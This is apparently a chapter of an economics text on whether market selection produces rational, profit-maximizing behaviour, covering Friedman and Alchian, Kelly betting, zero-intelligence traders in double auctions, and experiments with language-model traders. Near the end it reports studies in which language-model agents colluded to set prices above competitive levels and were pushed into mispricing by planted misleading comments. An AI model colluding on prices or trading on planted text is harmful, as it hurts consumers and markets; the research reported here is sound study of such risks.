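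## Does competition eliminate those who do not maximize?

A card dealer who undervalues a larger set of cards may never learn better, but he may lose his business to dealers who don't make this mistake. Friedman used a similar argument to defend the assumption that firms maximize profit. He wrote that firms that happen to behave as maximizers prosper and grow, while the others lose resources and can survive only if outsiders keep funding them. Economists call this process market selection, in which competition shifts wealth or market share from some decision rules to others. If Friedman was right, economists can treat the surviving firms as maximizers even if their managers never calculate marginal costs.

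### Beating the competition

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had made a weaker version of the argument three years earlier. He pointed out that "maximize profit" is often useless advice because each action a manager could take has a range of possible results. If one product offers a higher average profit and another a smaller risk of a large loss, the manager can't use the advice to choose between them. However he chooses, his firm will stay in business if it makes profits and disappear if it makes losses.

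Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has gas stations, so an economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be driving after a while. If the gas stations move to another road, the remaining traffic will be on that road instead, even though no driver has changed route.

The same reasoning applies to Lester's manufacturers, who said wages had little effect on how many people they employed. Suppose wages rise and no manager adjusts his workforce. The firms that already used less labor per machine now have lower costs than the rest and are more likely to survive, so the average firm ends up using less labor. Alchian concluded that interviews with managers could not refute the economists' prediction, because it concerns the whole population of firms.

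This argument supports predictions about the direction of change, but Alchian did not think it showed that survivors maximize anything. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everybody loafs. It may also survive by luck. He borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the loser of the first toss catches up. After ten years, about a hundred pairs will still be playing. So a company's survival for a hundred years is no evidence of skill unless we know how many companies started and what risks they took.

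Alchian also doubted that firms would find the best policy by trial and error. He compared a firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a heap of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to go down again to reach the top of the heap. If conditions keep changing, a firm can't tell whether this year's policy is better than last year's.

In 1951 the economist Stephen Enke made the stronger claim that when firms compete hard enough, only those that have almost or completely optimized, through skill or luck, will earn enough to survive. Economists could then predict an industry's long-run behavior as if every firm knew how to maximize its profit. Enke made an exception for isolated monopolies. Friedman's 1953 version is closer to Enke's than to Alchian's.

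### What the stronger claim needs

To get from "losers disappear" to "survivors behave like maximizers", we need at least four further assumptions:

- *Maximizers are present.* Competition can only favor rules that some firm is using. If every furniture maker adds 25% to its costs, the best of them will thrive, but it will still be adding 25%.
- *Rules persist.* Sidney Winter, an economist who began studying the argument in the 1960s, stressed that a firm must keep behaving in the way that made it successful. A firm that makes the best choice by accident and grows is no more likely to choose well next year.
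- *Losses shrink the loser.* A subsidy or a rich owner can keep a bad firm going. So can a lack of rivals, because if the only maker of a product starts to disappear, the price of the product goes up.
- *The ranking of rules is stable.* If a rule is profitable only while few firms use it, its success will eventually undermine it.

The Dutch-American economist Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that anyone whose reason for believing in maximization is selection should assume selection instead and work out what it implies. Economists who took this advice found that selection implies maximization only sometimes.

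### When maximizing firms lose

Winter and Richard Nelson built a model in which firms grow by reinvesting their earnings and profit maximizers eventually take over. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) explains that one rule is always the most profitable in this model because prices are fixed and all firms can use the same technology. Nelson and Winter knew that the most profitable rule might change in a real market, where the growth of some firms changes prices for all firms.

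Even with a stable ranking, the firm with the highest profit might not be the one that maximizes. *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (1989) considers a firm that gives up some profit in a way that hurts its competitors more. For example, suppose two firms have no costs and sell the same product at a price of $12 minus the total number of units they sell. If each sells 4 units, the price is $4 and each earns $16, and neither can earn more by changing its own output. If one of them sells 5 units anyway, the price falls to $3. That firm now earns $15, but its rival earns only $12. If both firms grow by reinvesting, the one that isn't maximizing will grow faster. (In an industry with many small firms, one firm's output barely affects the price, and this advantage disappears.)

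Maximizing profit can also put a firm's survival at risk. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) studied firms that have uncertain earnings and fail when they run out of capital. They defined a profit-maximizing firm as one that maximizes the expected value of all its dividends, with later dividends counting for less. They proved that such a firm is practically certain to fail eventually, while some other firms have a chance of surviving forever.

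An invented example shows why. Suppose a firm has $3 million, and each year it has a 60% chance of gaining $1 million and a 40% chance of losing $1 million. Its owners value a dividend 5% less for each year they wait. They maximize the value of their dividends by keeping at most $3 million in the firm and paying out anything above that, because further capital would protect the firm too little to justify the wait. But three losses in a row will then bankrupt it. The chance of this is 6.4% in any three years that start with $3 million in the firm, so it will eventually happen. On average, the firm lasts about 21 years.

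Another firm with the same capital and prospects pays a dividend of $100,000 a year. Because it earns $200,000 in an average year, it tends to build up reserves, and it has at least a 45% chance of never failing. But its dividends are worth less than $2 million to its owners, compared with $3.7 million for the maximizing firm.

Investors who understood this would not put $3 million into the cautious firm. But Dutta and Radner showed that less extreme policies can be safe enough to survive and profitable enough to attract money, provided investors can't earn the highest possible return everywhere. If new firms are varied enough, then after a long time nearly all the surviving firms will not have been maximizing profit. The result depends on bankruptcy being final. If the maximizing firm's owners could cheaply put in more money after a run of losses, the firm would not have to close.

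Changing prices can cause a different problem. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, analyzed an economy in which firms can grow only by reinvesting what they earn. In one of their examples, four firms turn the same input into different mixtures of two goods, which we can think of as cups and saucers:

| Output per unit of input | Cups | Saucers |
|---|---|---|
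| Firm 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Firm 2 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Firm 3 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Firm 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Firms 1 and 2 could together replace the other two. If firm 1 gets 90% of a unit of input and firm 2 gets 10%, they produce 0.905 cups and 0.19 saucers, which is more of both than firm 3 can make. With a 30/70 split, they also make more of both than firm 4 can.

But suppose people have little use for a cup without a saucer. When firm 1 grows too large, there are too many cups and their price collapses. Firm 1 then loses money and shrinks, while firm 2 grows until there are too many saucers. These swings may never die out, and they erode a firm's capital, since a firm that gains 50% one year and loses 50% the next has only 75% of its money left. Firms 3 and 4 make more balanced mixtures and lose less from the swings. In Blume and Easley's simulations, if consumers care enough about matching the goods,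 firms 3 and 4 drive out firms 1 and 2. In a similar case, a newcomer with firm 1's technology loses everything even if it starts with a third of the industry's capital.

The example refutes the claim that the surviving firms will run the economy as well as textbook theory predicts. It does not show that maximizers lose to firms that don't maximize, because all four firms may be maximizing profit with the technology they have. Blume and Easley proved that if two firms have the same technology and equally patient owners, a maximizer drives out a firm that keeps earning a clearly lower return.

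Investors who foresaw the swings in prices could prevent them by moving their money at the right time. They would also refuse to finance badly run firms, but investors with mistaken expectations may keep these firms in business. Whether competition eliminates badly run firms therefore depends partly on whether financial markets eliminate the mistaken investors.

### Two ways to bet on a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and Ann and Bob each bet all their wealth on every toss. Ann puts 60% on heads and 40% on tails, while Bob puts 80% on heads and 20% on tails. A winning dollar pays both of them the same.

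After heads, Ann's wealth relative to Bob's is multiplied by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. After tails, it is multiplied by 0.4/0.2, or 2. The odds don't affect these ratios because Ann and Bob face the same odds. To find the long-run trend we average the logarithms, since successive multiplications add up on a logarithmic scale:

0.6 × ln 0.75 + 0.4 × ln 2 = −0.173 + 0.277 = 0.105 per toss

If 100 tosses produce 60 heads and 40 tails, Ann's wealth grows by a factor of about 35,000 relative to Bob's. Bob gains on her in the 60 rounds that land heads, but he loses more ground than that in the 40 that land tails.

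Now suppose a bookmaker offers even odds, so that a winning dollar pays $2, and add Carl, who stakes everything on heads:

| | After heads | After tails | Average growth per toss | Typical long-run growth per toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (60/40) | × 1.2 | × 0.8 | +4% | +2% |
| Bob (80/20) | × 1.6 | × 0.4 | +12% | −8% |
| Carl (100/0) | × 2 | × 0 | +20% | ruin |

Carl knows the true odds and is risk-neutral, so his utility is his wealth in dollars. He is choosing correctly by his own standard, because no other bet has a higher expected utility. He satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the first tails ruins him. He has a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten tosses, but if he does, he will have 1,024 times what he started with, which is why his average wealth is so high.

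A bettor who stakes money in proportion to the true probabilities gets the fastest typical growth in wealth, as the physicist John Kelly worked out in 1956. This strategy also maximizes expected utility for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. But the bettor may not know any of this and could simply be following a family tradition. Competition rewards her for growth, whatever her reasons. Any selection process, including the training of an AI system, favors what it rewards, which may differ from what a given maximizer is trying to achieve.

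### When only beliefs and patience matter

Carl's ruin seems to contradict some well-known theorems. In 2000 Alvaro Sandroni showed that if traders are equally patient and some of them have correct beliefs, every trader who survives in the long run will make accurate predictions. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) proved that in economies with complete markets, where people can bet on every possible event, a trader's survival depends only on patience and beliefs, not on attitude to risk.

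These theorems don't apply to Carl. According to *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008), they require that an extra dollar be worth less to a trader the richer he is, and that it become immensely valuable as he approaches having nothing. A trader who meets these conditions would not stake everything on heads.

The theorems also cover traders who bet against one another, so the odds change as wealth moves between them. Suppose Bob knows the true odds too, and stakes 80% on heads because he is only slightly averse to risk. (At even odds, this is the best choice for someone whose utility rises with roughly the 0.7 power of wealth.) If the bookmaker never changes the odds, Bob's money will dwindle. In a market, the price of a ticket that pays $1 on heads moves toward 60 cents as traders with correct beliefs become richer. At that price, betting on heads brings no average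 gain, so Bob has no reason to take the risk. He will buy equal numbers of heads and tails tickets, spending 60 cents of each dollar on heads, like Ann. This assumes that the traders' total wealth doesn't depend on the coin.

Mistaken beliefs are more dangerous, because a trader who thinks heads has an 80% chance will keep overpaying for it. For repeated events such as coin tosses, Blume and Easley combine beliefs and patience in a survival index:

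s = ln β − [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

Here p is the true probability, q is what the trader believes it to be, and β measures the trader's patience. A trader with β = 0.95 values a dollar next period at 95 cents now. The expression in brackets is zero if the trader is right and grows with the error. Traders whose index is lower than another trader's eventually vanish. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.8, the error lowers the trader's index by 0.105, as in the comparison between Ann and Bob.

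Patience can make up for such an error. A trader with β = 0.95 who wrongly believes in 80% will drive out a trader with β = 0.85 who knows the truth, because the difference in patience, ln 0.95 − ln 0.85 = 0.111, outweighs the error. The price of the heads ticket will then settle at the wrong value, 80 cents. If everyone is equally patient but nobody is right, the trader with the smallest error takes over, so prices end up no more accurate than that trader's beliefs.

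The index also shows that selection can be slow. A trader who puts the probability at 62% instead of 60% loses ground at a rate of only 0.0008 per toss. The better-informed trader would need more than 800 tosses to double her wealth relative to the other's, and luck could easily hide the difference for longer.

*Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010), another summary of this work, lists the conditions under which markets favor correct beliefs: complete markets, equally patient traders, and a limit on total consumption. If the economy grows without limit, attitudes to risk can matter again, because the utility function that describes a trader's attitude to risk also determines how willing the trader is to save for a richer future.

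Most of these results compare expected utility maximizers with one another, so they don't show that people who violate the axioms lose their money. In 2008 the economist Scott Condie studied one group of violators, traders who dislike unknown odds as people do with Ellsberg's urn. He modeled them as judging each portfolio by the worst probabilities they consider possible. If the economy as a whole carries risk, and the true probabilities are well within the range they consider possible, traders with correct beliefs drive them out of the market. If the economy as a whole carries no risk, they can survive by taking no risks, but then they don't affect prices.

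### Optimists and noise traders

Selection can fail when a market doesn't offer the right bets. In an example from Blume and Easley, two traders start with equal wealth and save by buying the same asset, which doubles their money every period. One knows this, but the other always expects it to triple. Because the optimist expects more from saving, he saves more. After ten periods, the well-informed trader has less than 2% of their combined wealth.

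The well-informed trader saves the right amount for the return he correctly expects. He would like to bet against the optimist's prediction, but he can buy only the asset itself. Blume and Easley report that in a more complicated version of the example, adding such bets would make the optimist vanish. They admit that the example is contrived, but people in real markets also cannot bet on many of the things they disagree about.

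The economist Fischer Black used the term "noise traders" in 1986 for people who trade on worthless information as if it were valuable. Brad De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued in 1990 that noise traders can earn higher average returns than well-informed investors because they take more risk. At even odds, Bob also earns a higher average return than Ann by taking more risk, 12% compared with 4%, though his typical result is a loss. The 1990 model kept the number of noise traders fixed, so it couldn't show whether they would survive.

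A year later, the same four economists let the traders' wealth change. They concluded that overconfident traders could come to dominate a market as a group, even though any one of them would probably fall behind. Blume and Easley objected that the traders in this model have no effect on prices, so well-informed investors can't profit from the others' mistakes. They also rejected the reasoning about groups. If a million people bet like Bob, each on a separate coin, a few very lucky ones will keep the group's average growth near 12% for dozens of tosses. But nobody stays lucky enough forever, so with any fixed number of bettors, each person's share and the group's total share eventually shrink.

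Blume and Easley are right about the long run, but the long run can be far off. By a rough calculation, a million people betting like Bob would stay ahead of a million people betting like Ann for several hundred tosses. If each toss represented a year's investment results, the theorem would have little bearing on any existing market.

### Firms that stay inefficient

Researchers have also looked for firms that survive while passing up profits. In an experiment published in 2013, Nicholas Bloom and four colleagues gave large textile firms near Mumbai free management consulting. Many of the factories kept poor records of their stock and did little to find out why their fabric had defects. The consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant in the experiment. They then spent four more months at randomly chosen plants, helping managers adopt practices from a list of 38. The list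 included regular machine maintenance and recording the causes of defects, and most of the practices on it were routine elsewhere.

Productivity at these plants rose by 17% in the first year compared with the others, and Bloom and colleagues estimated that profits rose by around $300,000 a year per plant. Within three years, the firms that received the help had also opened more plants. The owners had missed out on this money unintentionally, because some had never heard of the practices and others didn't believe they would pay.

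Better-run rivals had not driven these firms out, partly because high tariffs limited foreign competition and starting a new firm took a lot of capital. Well-managed firms also grew slowly, because owners were reluctant to trust anyone outside the family to run a plant. An owner's number of male relatives predicted the size of his firm better than the quality of its management did. Friedman's argument requires profitable rules to spread as the firms using them expand, but here family size limited that expansion.

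When the researchers returned about nine years after the experiment, the plants that received help had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted, often after a manager left. They were still better run than the comparison plants. The practices had spread to other plants owned by the same firms, but hardly at all to other firms. So profitable rules may not persist even within a firm, and competitors may not copy them.

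Firms can fail to maximize profit even in unprotected markets. Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow reported in 2019 that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, although local incomes and competition vary widely. Customers in rich areas usually react less strongly to price, so a chain that maximized profit would charge them more. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that uniform pricing reduces the median chain's profit by about $16 million a year.

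That is a lot of money for a manager to overlook, but it may be too little to put a chain out of business. Suppose an item costs the chain $1, and a 1% price increase reduces sales by about 2.5% in one store and 3% in another. The same markup formula gives best prices of $1.67 and $1.50. A chain that charges $1.57 in both stores loses less than 1% of its gross profit on the item, because the change in units sold offsets most of the change in profit per unit. The loss would be larger if the stores differed more.

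The $16 million is also an estimate of what the chains could earn if charging different prices in different stores had no other costs. People in the industry told DellaVigna and Gentzkow that they worried about their brand's image, and customers who found they were paying more than people across town might shop elsewhere. If so, uniform pricing may be closer to maximizing than it looks. But people in the industry also often mentioned inertia. Average prices differed between chains roughly as maximization predicts, so the chains seem to get their general price level about right but miss the adjustments from store to store. This puts a chain behind its rivals only if some of them set prices locally, and few did.

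## Can random traders produce the results expected of rational ones?

Market selection takes time, and some badly run firms survive it. In 1962 the Chicago economist Gary Becker pointed out that a market can look rational even if nobody in it learns or goes broke, because even a shopper who chooses at random can't spend more than they have, and a rise in price reduces what they can afford.

Suppose each shopper has $12 to spend on rice and beans and is equally likely to pick any way of dividing it. When rice costs $1 a pound, a shopper may buy anything from 0 to 12 pounds, and buys 6 on average. When it costs $2, the range is 0 to 6 pounds and the average is 3. With income I and price p, the formula that Peck (2006) gives for Becker's case is

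average purchase = I/(2p)

so the average falls whenever the price rises. Individual shoppers are less orderly. If each makes a fresh random choice, a quarter of them will buy more rice after the price doubles.

Peck adds that a single shopper who maximizes x × y, and so spends half her money on each good, would buy exactly these average amounts. An economist who saw only the totals could therefore treat the crowd as one consistent maximizer, although nobody in it compared baskets. The law of demand holds more reliably for random shoppers than for rational ones, since a family that maximizes utility may eat more rice when its price rises, as some families in Hunan did.

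According to *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, economists have used this model both to defend "as if" arguments and to test the theory of rational choice. It helps the defense because it predicts a falling demand curve even if people are irrational. But that means a falling demand curve is no evidence that people maximize.

That same year, Israel Kirzner replied that Becker's shoppers all take the price as given. According to Econlib's summary of his argument, a market can't reach equilibrium if everyone does that, so at least some people must be acting purposefully. Becker had shown how random shoppers respond to a price, but he hadn't explained how the price is set.

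### Smith's double auctions

The textbook account of prices goes back to Walras, who imagined an auctioneer calling out prices until supply equals demand, with no trade before then. Few real markets work this way. In 1948 Edward Chamberlin of Harvard had students walk around and bargain in pairs. Their prices varied widely, and they missed some of the possible gains from trade.

Vernon Smith, who had taken part in one of Chamberlin's experiments as a student, changed the rules and published the results in 1962. In his double auctions, buyers called out bids and sellers called out offers for everyone to hear, and a trade took place when someone accepted one. Each buyer knew only what a unit was worth to them, and each seller knew only their own cost.

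In one of Smith's experiments, eleven buyers had values from $0.75 to $3.25, in steps of 25 cents, and eleven sellers had costs over the same range. Supply and demand met at a price of $2 and six trades, though none of the participants could have known this. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) reprints Smith's figures. The average price was $1.80 in the first round and $2.03 in the fifth, when six trades took place. The typical distance from $2 shrank from 11.8% of the price to 3.5%. Thousands of later experiments have produced similar results.

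### Traders with no intelligence

Many people blamed automated trading programs for the 1987 stock market crash. Sunder recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that he doubted this explanation and began teaching a course at Carnegie Mellon University in which students wrote trading programs. The students wanted to compete against a program of his, so he and Dhananjay Gode wrote a strategy in one line of code. A seller asks for a random price between the unit's cost and $200, the highest price allowed. A buyer bids a random amount between zero and what the unit is worth to that buyer. The program has no memory and no method for getting a good price, but it never proposes a trade at a loss.

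Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, compared these traders with business students and with a second kind of random trader, which could name any price from $1 to $200 even if it lost money. Each market had twelve traders, and Gode and Sunder tried five different sets of values and costs. Their main measure was allocative efficiency, the gains from trade that a market realizes as a share of the largest gains possible. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, reviews the results:

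| Traders | Allocative efficiency | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Students | about 99% | quickly settle near the predicted price |
| Random, never at a loss | about 99% | scattered, but closer to the prediction late in each period |
| Random, no restriction | about 90% at best | do not settle |

Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug in their software that would explain the second row, then confirmed the result with simple mathematical models. They concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes mostly from its rules and little from the traders' motives, intelligence or learning.

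### Why refusing to lose is nearly enough

Efficiency depends only on who trades. If a buyer values a good at $10 and the seller's cost is $4, a trade creates a gain of $6 at any price, because a higher price moves money from the buyer to the seller. So traders can bargain badly without reducing the total gain, as long as the same people end up trading.

Suppose three buyers value a good at 10, 8 and 6, three sellers have costs of 2, 4 and 7, and each of them can trade one unit. The largest possible total gain is (10 + 8) − (2 + 4) = 12, which comes from the two buyers who value the good most and the two sellers with the lowest costs. Buyers and sellers meet at random, trade at any price that leaves neither with a loss, and continue until no such trade remains.

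1. The buyer at 6 and the seller at 7 are the only pair who can't trade without a loss. If these two are left over, the other four have traded and the gain is 12.
2. If nobody is left over, the gain is (10 + 8 + 6) − (2 + 4 + 7) = 11.

Trading can't end any other way, so the market achieves at least 11/12 (about 92%) of the possible gain, whatever prices people agree on.

The no-loss rule makes little difference in this market, because six people who all traded without it would also gain 11. It matters far more if the third buyer's value is 1 and the third seller's cost is 12. The largest possible gain is still 12, and the market always reaches it with the rule, because neither of these two can find a partner. Without the rule, all six may trade, and the total gain is then 19 − 18 = 1.

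The rule against trading at a loss isn't always enough by itself to produce the largest possible gain. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives an example with five buyers, willing to pay at most 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers, willing to accept at least 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The largest possible total gain is 15. If the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on, nobody loses, but the five trades gain only 1 each, for a total of 5.

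A double auction makes this outcome unlikely because the highest bid and the lowest offer have priority. If prices can range from 0 to 10, a random bid from the buyer who values the good at 10 has a 45% chance of matching or beating a random offer from the seller whose cost is 1, but only a 5% chance with the seller whose cost is 9. So the pairs with the most to gain tend to trade first and leave the market.

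Priority for high bids also limits how much a market can lose when the wrong person buys. Suppose one unit is for sale and costs the seller nothing. One buyer values it at 1, and a huge number of others value it at β, which is less than 1. Each buyer makes one random bid between zero and their own value, and the highest bid wins. With so many of the others bidding, the best of their bids will be almost exactly β. The first buyer bids less than that with probability β, and the market then loses 1 − β. The expected loss is therefore

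β(1 − β) ≤ 1/4

As β rises, the wrong buyer wins more often but the mistake gets smaller, so expected efficiency can't fall below 75%. Sunder reports that letting sellers make random offers too raises the minimum to 81%, provided the traders can keep trying. If they get only one round, the minimum is 50%, because many buyers and sellers fail to agree on a price.

### How much rationality the rule contains

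Gode and Sunder treated the no-loss rule as a budget constraint that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no market could impose it. An exchange can stop a woman with $200 from bidding $250. But if the good is worth only $90 to her, she has to stop herself from bidding $150, because the exchange doesn't know what the good is worth to her. Game theorists call this restraint individual rationality, which means never agreeing to a trade that leaves you worse off by your own standards. Random traders who have it reach 99% efficiency and those who lack it do much worse, so Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the traders' behavior matters after all.

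The critics are right about any market in which people's values are private, because nobody else can then enforce the rule against trading at a loss. An experimenter who assigns the values can enforce it in software, which may be why it looked like part of the market. In his later review, Sunder describes the rule as a weak form of rationality that falls far short of maximization. The random trader also has a fixed value for the good, whereas many of the people who priced long shots and safe bets did not value them consistently.

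In *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box*, Gode, Spear and Sunder (2004) gave each random trader a utility function over two goods. The traders proposed exchanges at random from those that would increase their own utility. They kept trading until no exchange could benefit both sides, so the outcome was efficient. The final division of goods was close to the one that the theory of competition predicts, though some traders did better than predicted and others did worse. These traders had perfectly consistent preferences and differed from rational traders only in not trying to find the best available exchange.

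### Where the traders' intelligence matters

Random traders are less successful at reproducing prices. Gjerstad and Shachat found that the standard deviation of prices in a typical trading period was 8.53 with random traders who avoid losses and 1.70 with people. The random traders' prices come closer to the prediction late in a period, but only because the traders with the most to gain have already left. Prices are as scattered as before when the next period begins, because random traders, unlike people, don't remember what they paid last time.

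Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that even the average price random traders reach can differ predictably from the equilibrium price when supply and demand are not symmetric. Suppose twenty sellers each have a unit that costs them $50, and ten buyers each value a unit at $100. Half the sellers will sell nothing, so competition should drive the price down to about $50. But a random seller who fails to sell doesn't learn to ask for less. Every trade takes place between $50 and $100, and the average stays above $50 however long the market runs. Efficiency still reaches 100% once every buyer has found a seller.

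Cliff's remedy was a trader that adjusts its profit margin. It raises the margin when recent deals suggest it could have got a better price, and lowers it when it is missing out on trades. *Market-Based Systems* (Cliff 2008) describes a 2001 IBM experiment in which people traded against programs of this kind. The programs earned about 103% of their theoretical equilibrium profits, while the people earned about 88% of theirs. So a trader's intelligence can greatly affect its own earnings, even if it hardly affects the total.

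It can also matter to the market as a whole. In 2002, Paul Brewer and three colleagues replaced each unit as soon as it was traded, so that the most eager traders never left. Prices still converged when people traded, but not when random traders did.

Traders in a stock market aren't told what a share is worth. Even so, *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets* (Farmer, Patelli and Zovko, 2005) explained a good deal of data from the London Stock Exchange with a model in which orders arrive at random. The model's inputs were the measured rates at which people placed and canceled orders for 11 stocks. It accounted for 96% of the variation among stocks in the gap between the best bid and the best offer, and for 76% of the variation in how fast prices drifted. Because the rates are inputs, the model doesn't explain why people place more orders for one stock than another.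 It also can't predict whether a price will rise.

### Language models in Smith's market

Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, draws the usual lesson from Gode and Sunder, that a market's efficiency comes mostly from its rules. She expects the rules to matter even more when the traders are AI programs whose goals we can't see. If good rules were enough, capable AI systems would trade at least as efficiently as random programs do.

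Struski and colleagues tested this by repeating Smith's experiment with language models, using the same eleven values and eleven costs. They told each trader to maximize its own profit. Each round had up to 300 turns, and on each turn the software picked a trader at random, who could improve on the best bid or offer or accept one. They ran ten experiments with each of three models from early 2026, and every trader in an experiment was a copy of the same model.

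| | Efficiency, round 1 | Efficiency, round 5 | Distance from $2, round 1 | Distance from $2, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 67% | 20.1% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 72% | 24.7% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 91% | 27.6% | 11.7% |
| Smith's participants | not reported | not reported | 11.8% | 3.5% |

GPT-5.4 did worst because its traders held out for tiny advantages. They improved on each other's quotes a cent at a time and rarely accepted one until the bid and the offer had almost met. Many rounds ended before that happened, with two to four trades on average instead of six. But when the other side of the market had quoted first, the first trader to respond almost always opened at its own limit, offering to give up its entire profit.

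A random trader avoids this trap because it often proposes a price that gives away most of the gain. In that sense, GPT-5.4's traders did worse because they tried to do well. But Struski and colleagues did not run random traders in the same market, so we can't compare the models' efficiency directly with the 99% in Gode and Sunder's market. They also acknowledge that more turns might have led to more trades. The smallest model did best, though they warn that they did not design the experiment to test the effect of model size.

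### When all the traders make the same mistake

Random traders have another advantage, which is that their errors are independent and largely cancel out. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, examined what happens when traders' errors are correlated. If each of N traders makes errors with variance σ², and ρ is the average correlation between two traders' errors, the variance of the average error is

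(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as the number of traders grows. Ross and colleagues asked seven language models how they would trade in 64 situations and removed the part of each answer that the gap between price and fair value could explain. The remainders were so correlated across models that averaging any number of models would reduce the variance by only about half.

More capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, and whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the 21 pairs come from only seven models, so one unusual model affects six pairs. The remainders may also include sensible responses to other information, such as a recent trend in the price.

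Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for a single asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Language models traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. The models received a noisy estimate of the true value, and the more models there were, the more closely the price followed the true value.

The result reversed when every model also read eight comments in each round claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. With these comments, the price in a market made up entirely of language models was five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

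This is an extreme case, because the false comments all told the models to trade on the lower estimate. Real traders would also have a chance to profit by betting against the crowd. Still, the random traders did better here only because they couldn't read the comments.

### Language models that set prices

Sellers who pursue profit intelligently may also move a market away from the competitive result on purpose. The two firms without costs described earlier each earned $16 by selling 4 units, at a price of $12 minus $1 for each unit they sold in total. If both cut back to 3 units, the price rises to $6 and each earns $18. Either firm could then earn $20 by returning to 4 units while the other stays at 3. A firm that thinks only about the current round will do this, but one that expects its rival to retaliate may not.

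In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 programs set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. They instructed each program to earn as much as possible in the long run, without mentioning cooperation. The programs soon settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the instructions had a large effect. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales.

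Later experiments found similar behavior in other settings. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin and colleagues reported that language models competing in several products tended to divide the products among themselves. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that sellers colluded more when they could message each other.

High prices alone don't prove that the programs understand what they are doing. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three colleagues got high prices from simple learning programs, which repeated whatever had been profitable before and needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to reach those prices. Struski and colleagues add that treating a high price as a sign of collusion assumes that models which don't collude would reach the competitive price, but their models often didn't. Gemini's average price was between $2.18 and $2.26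 from the second round on, although the sellers couldn't communicate privately and the buyers were copies of the same model.

### From the market back to the trader

A successful prediction about a market is evidence about its traders only if different traders would have produced a different result. Students and random traders who avoid losses both reach about 99% efficiency, so we can't tell them apart by efficiency. We can tell them apart by how widely prices scatter, or by changing the rules, such as replacing units as soon as someone trades them. An inefficient market doesn't show that its traders are stupid either, since GPT-5.4 could easily explain how a double auction works.

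This helps economists who only want to forecast totals. If the rules of a market produce the result, the forecast may hold for traders nobody has studied, as long as they refuse to trade at a loss, don't hold out too long, and don't all make the same mistake. But Omohundro's chess machine acts alone, so there are no other machines whose errors could cancel out its own.

The random trader is also a counterexample to a simple version of the coherence argument. It places a fixed value on the good and never trades at a loss, so no series of trades can leave it worse off. Yet it will sell something that cost it $50 for $51, even if another buyer would have paid $90. A trader can therefore be safe from money pumps without maximizing its profit.

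## Do current AI systems choose like expected utility maximizers?

Gode and Sunder set what a unit was worth to each of their random traders. Nobody gives a language model a utility function, so researchers must infer from its choices whether it behaves as if it had one. They use much the same tests as for people, asking the model to choose between two options, name prices, or divide a budget among several goods. Models are convenient subjects because they can answer thousands of questions, and earlier questions don't affect their answers unless the researcher includes them in the prompt.

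### How a language model makes a choice

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next, and higher scores make tokens more likely. If the model has to answer A or B, and the scores are u(A) and u(B), the odds are

P(A)/P(B) = exp((u(A) − u(B))/τ)

where τ is the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the output is. If A scores 1 point more than B and τ is 1, the model answers A about 73% of the time. If τ is 0.5, it does so about 88% of the time. Researchers can read the scores of models whose developers have published the weights. For most other models they ask the same question 20 or 50 times and count the answers.

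Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this is exactly the formula Daniel McFadden introduced in the 1970s to analyze people's choices. The scores in McFadden's model are utilities, which economists have to infer from what people choose, but anyone can look up the scores in an open language model.

The model's scores don't yet show that it has preferences. They rank the possible answers to any single question, just as some utility function fits any sequence of actions. Attributing preferences to the model is informative only if the scores stay consistent across questions. Researchers test this by swapping the order of the options, changing the wording, adding an option nobody should want, or comparing three options in separate pairs.

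### High scores on an easy test

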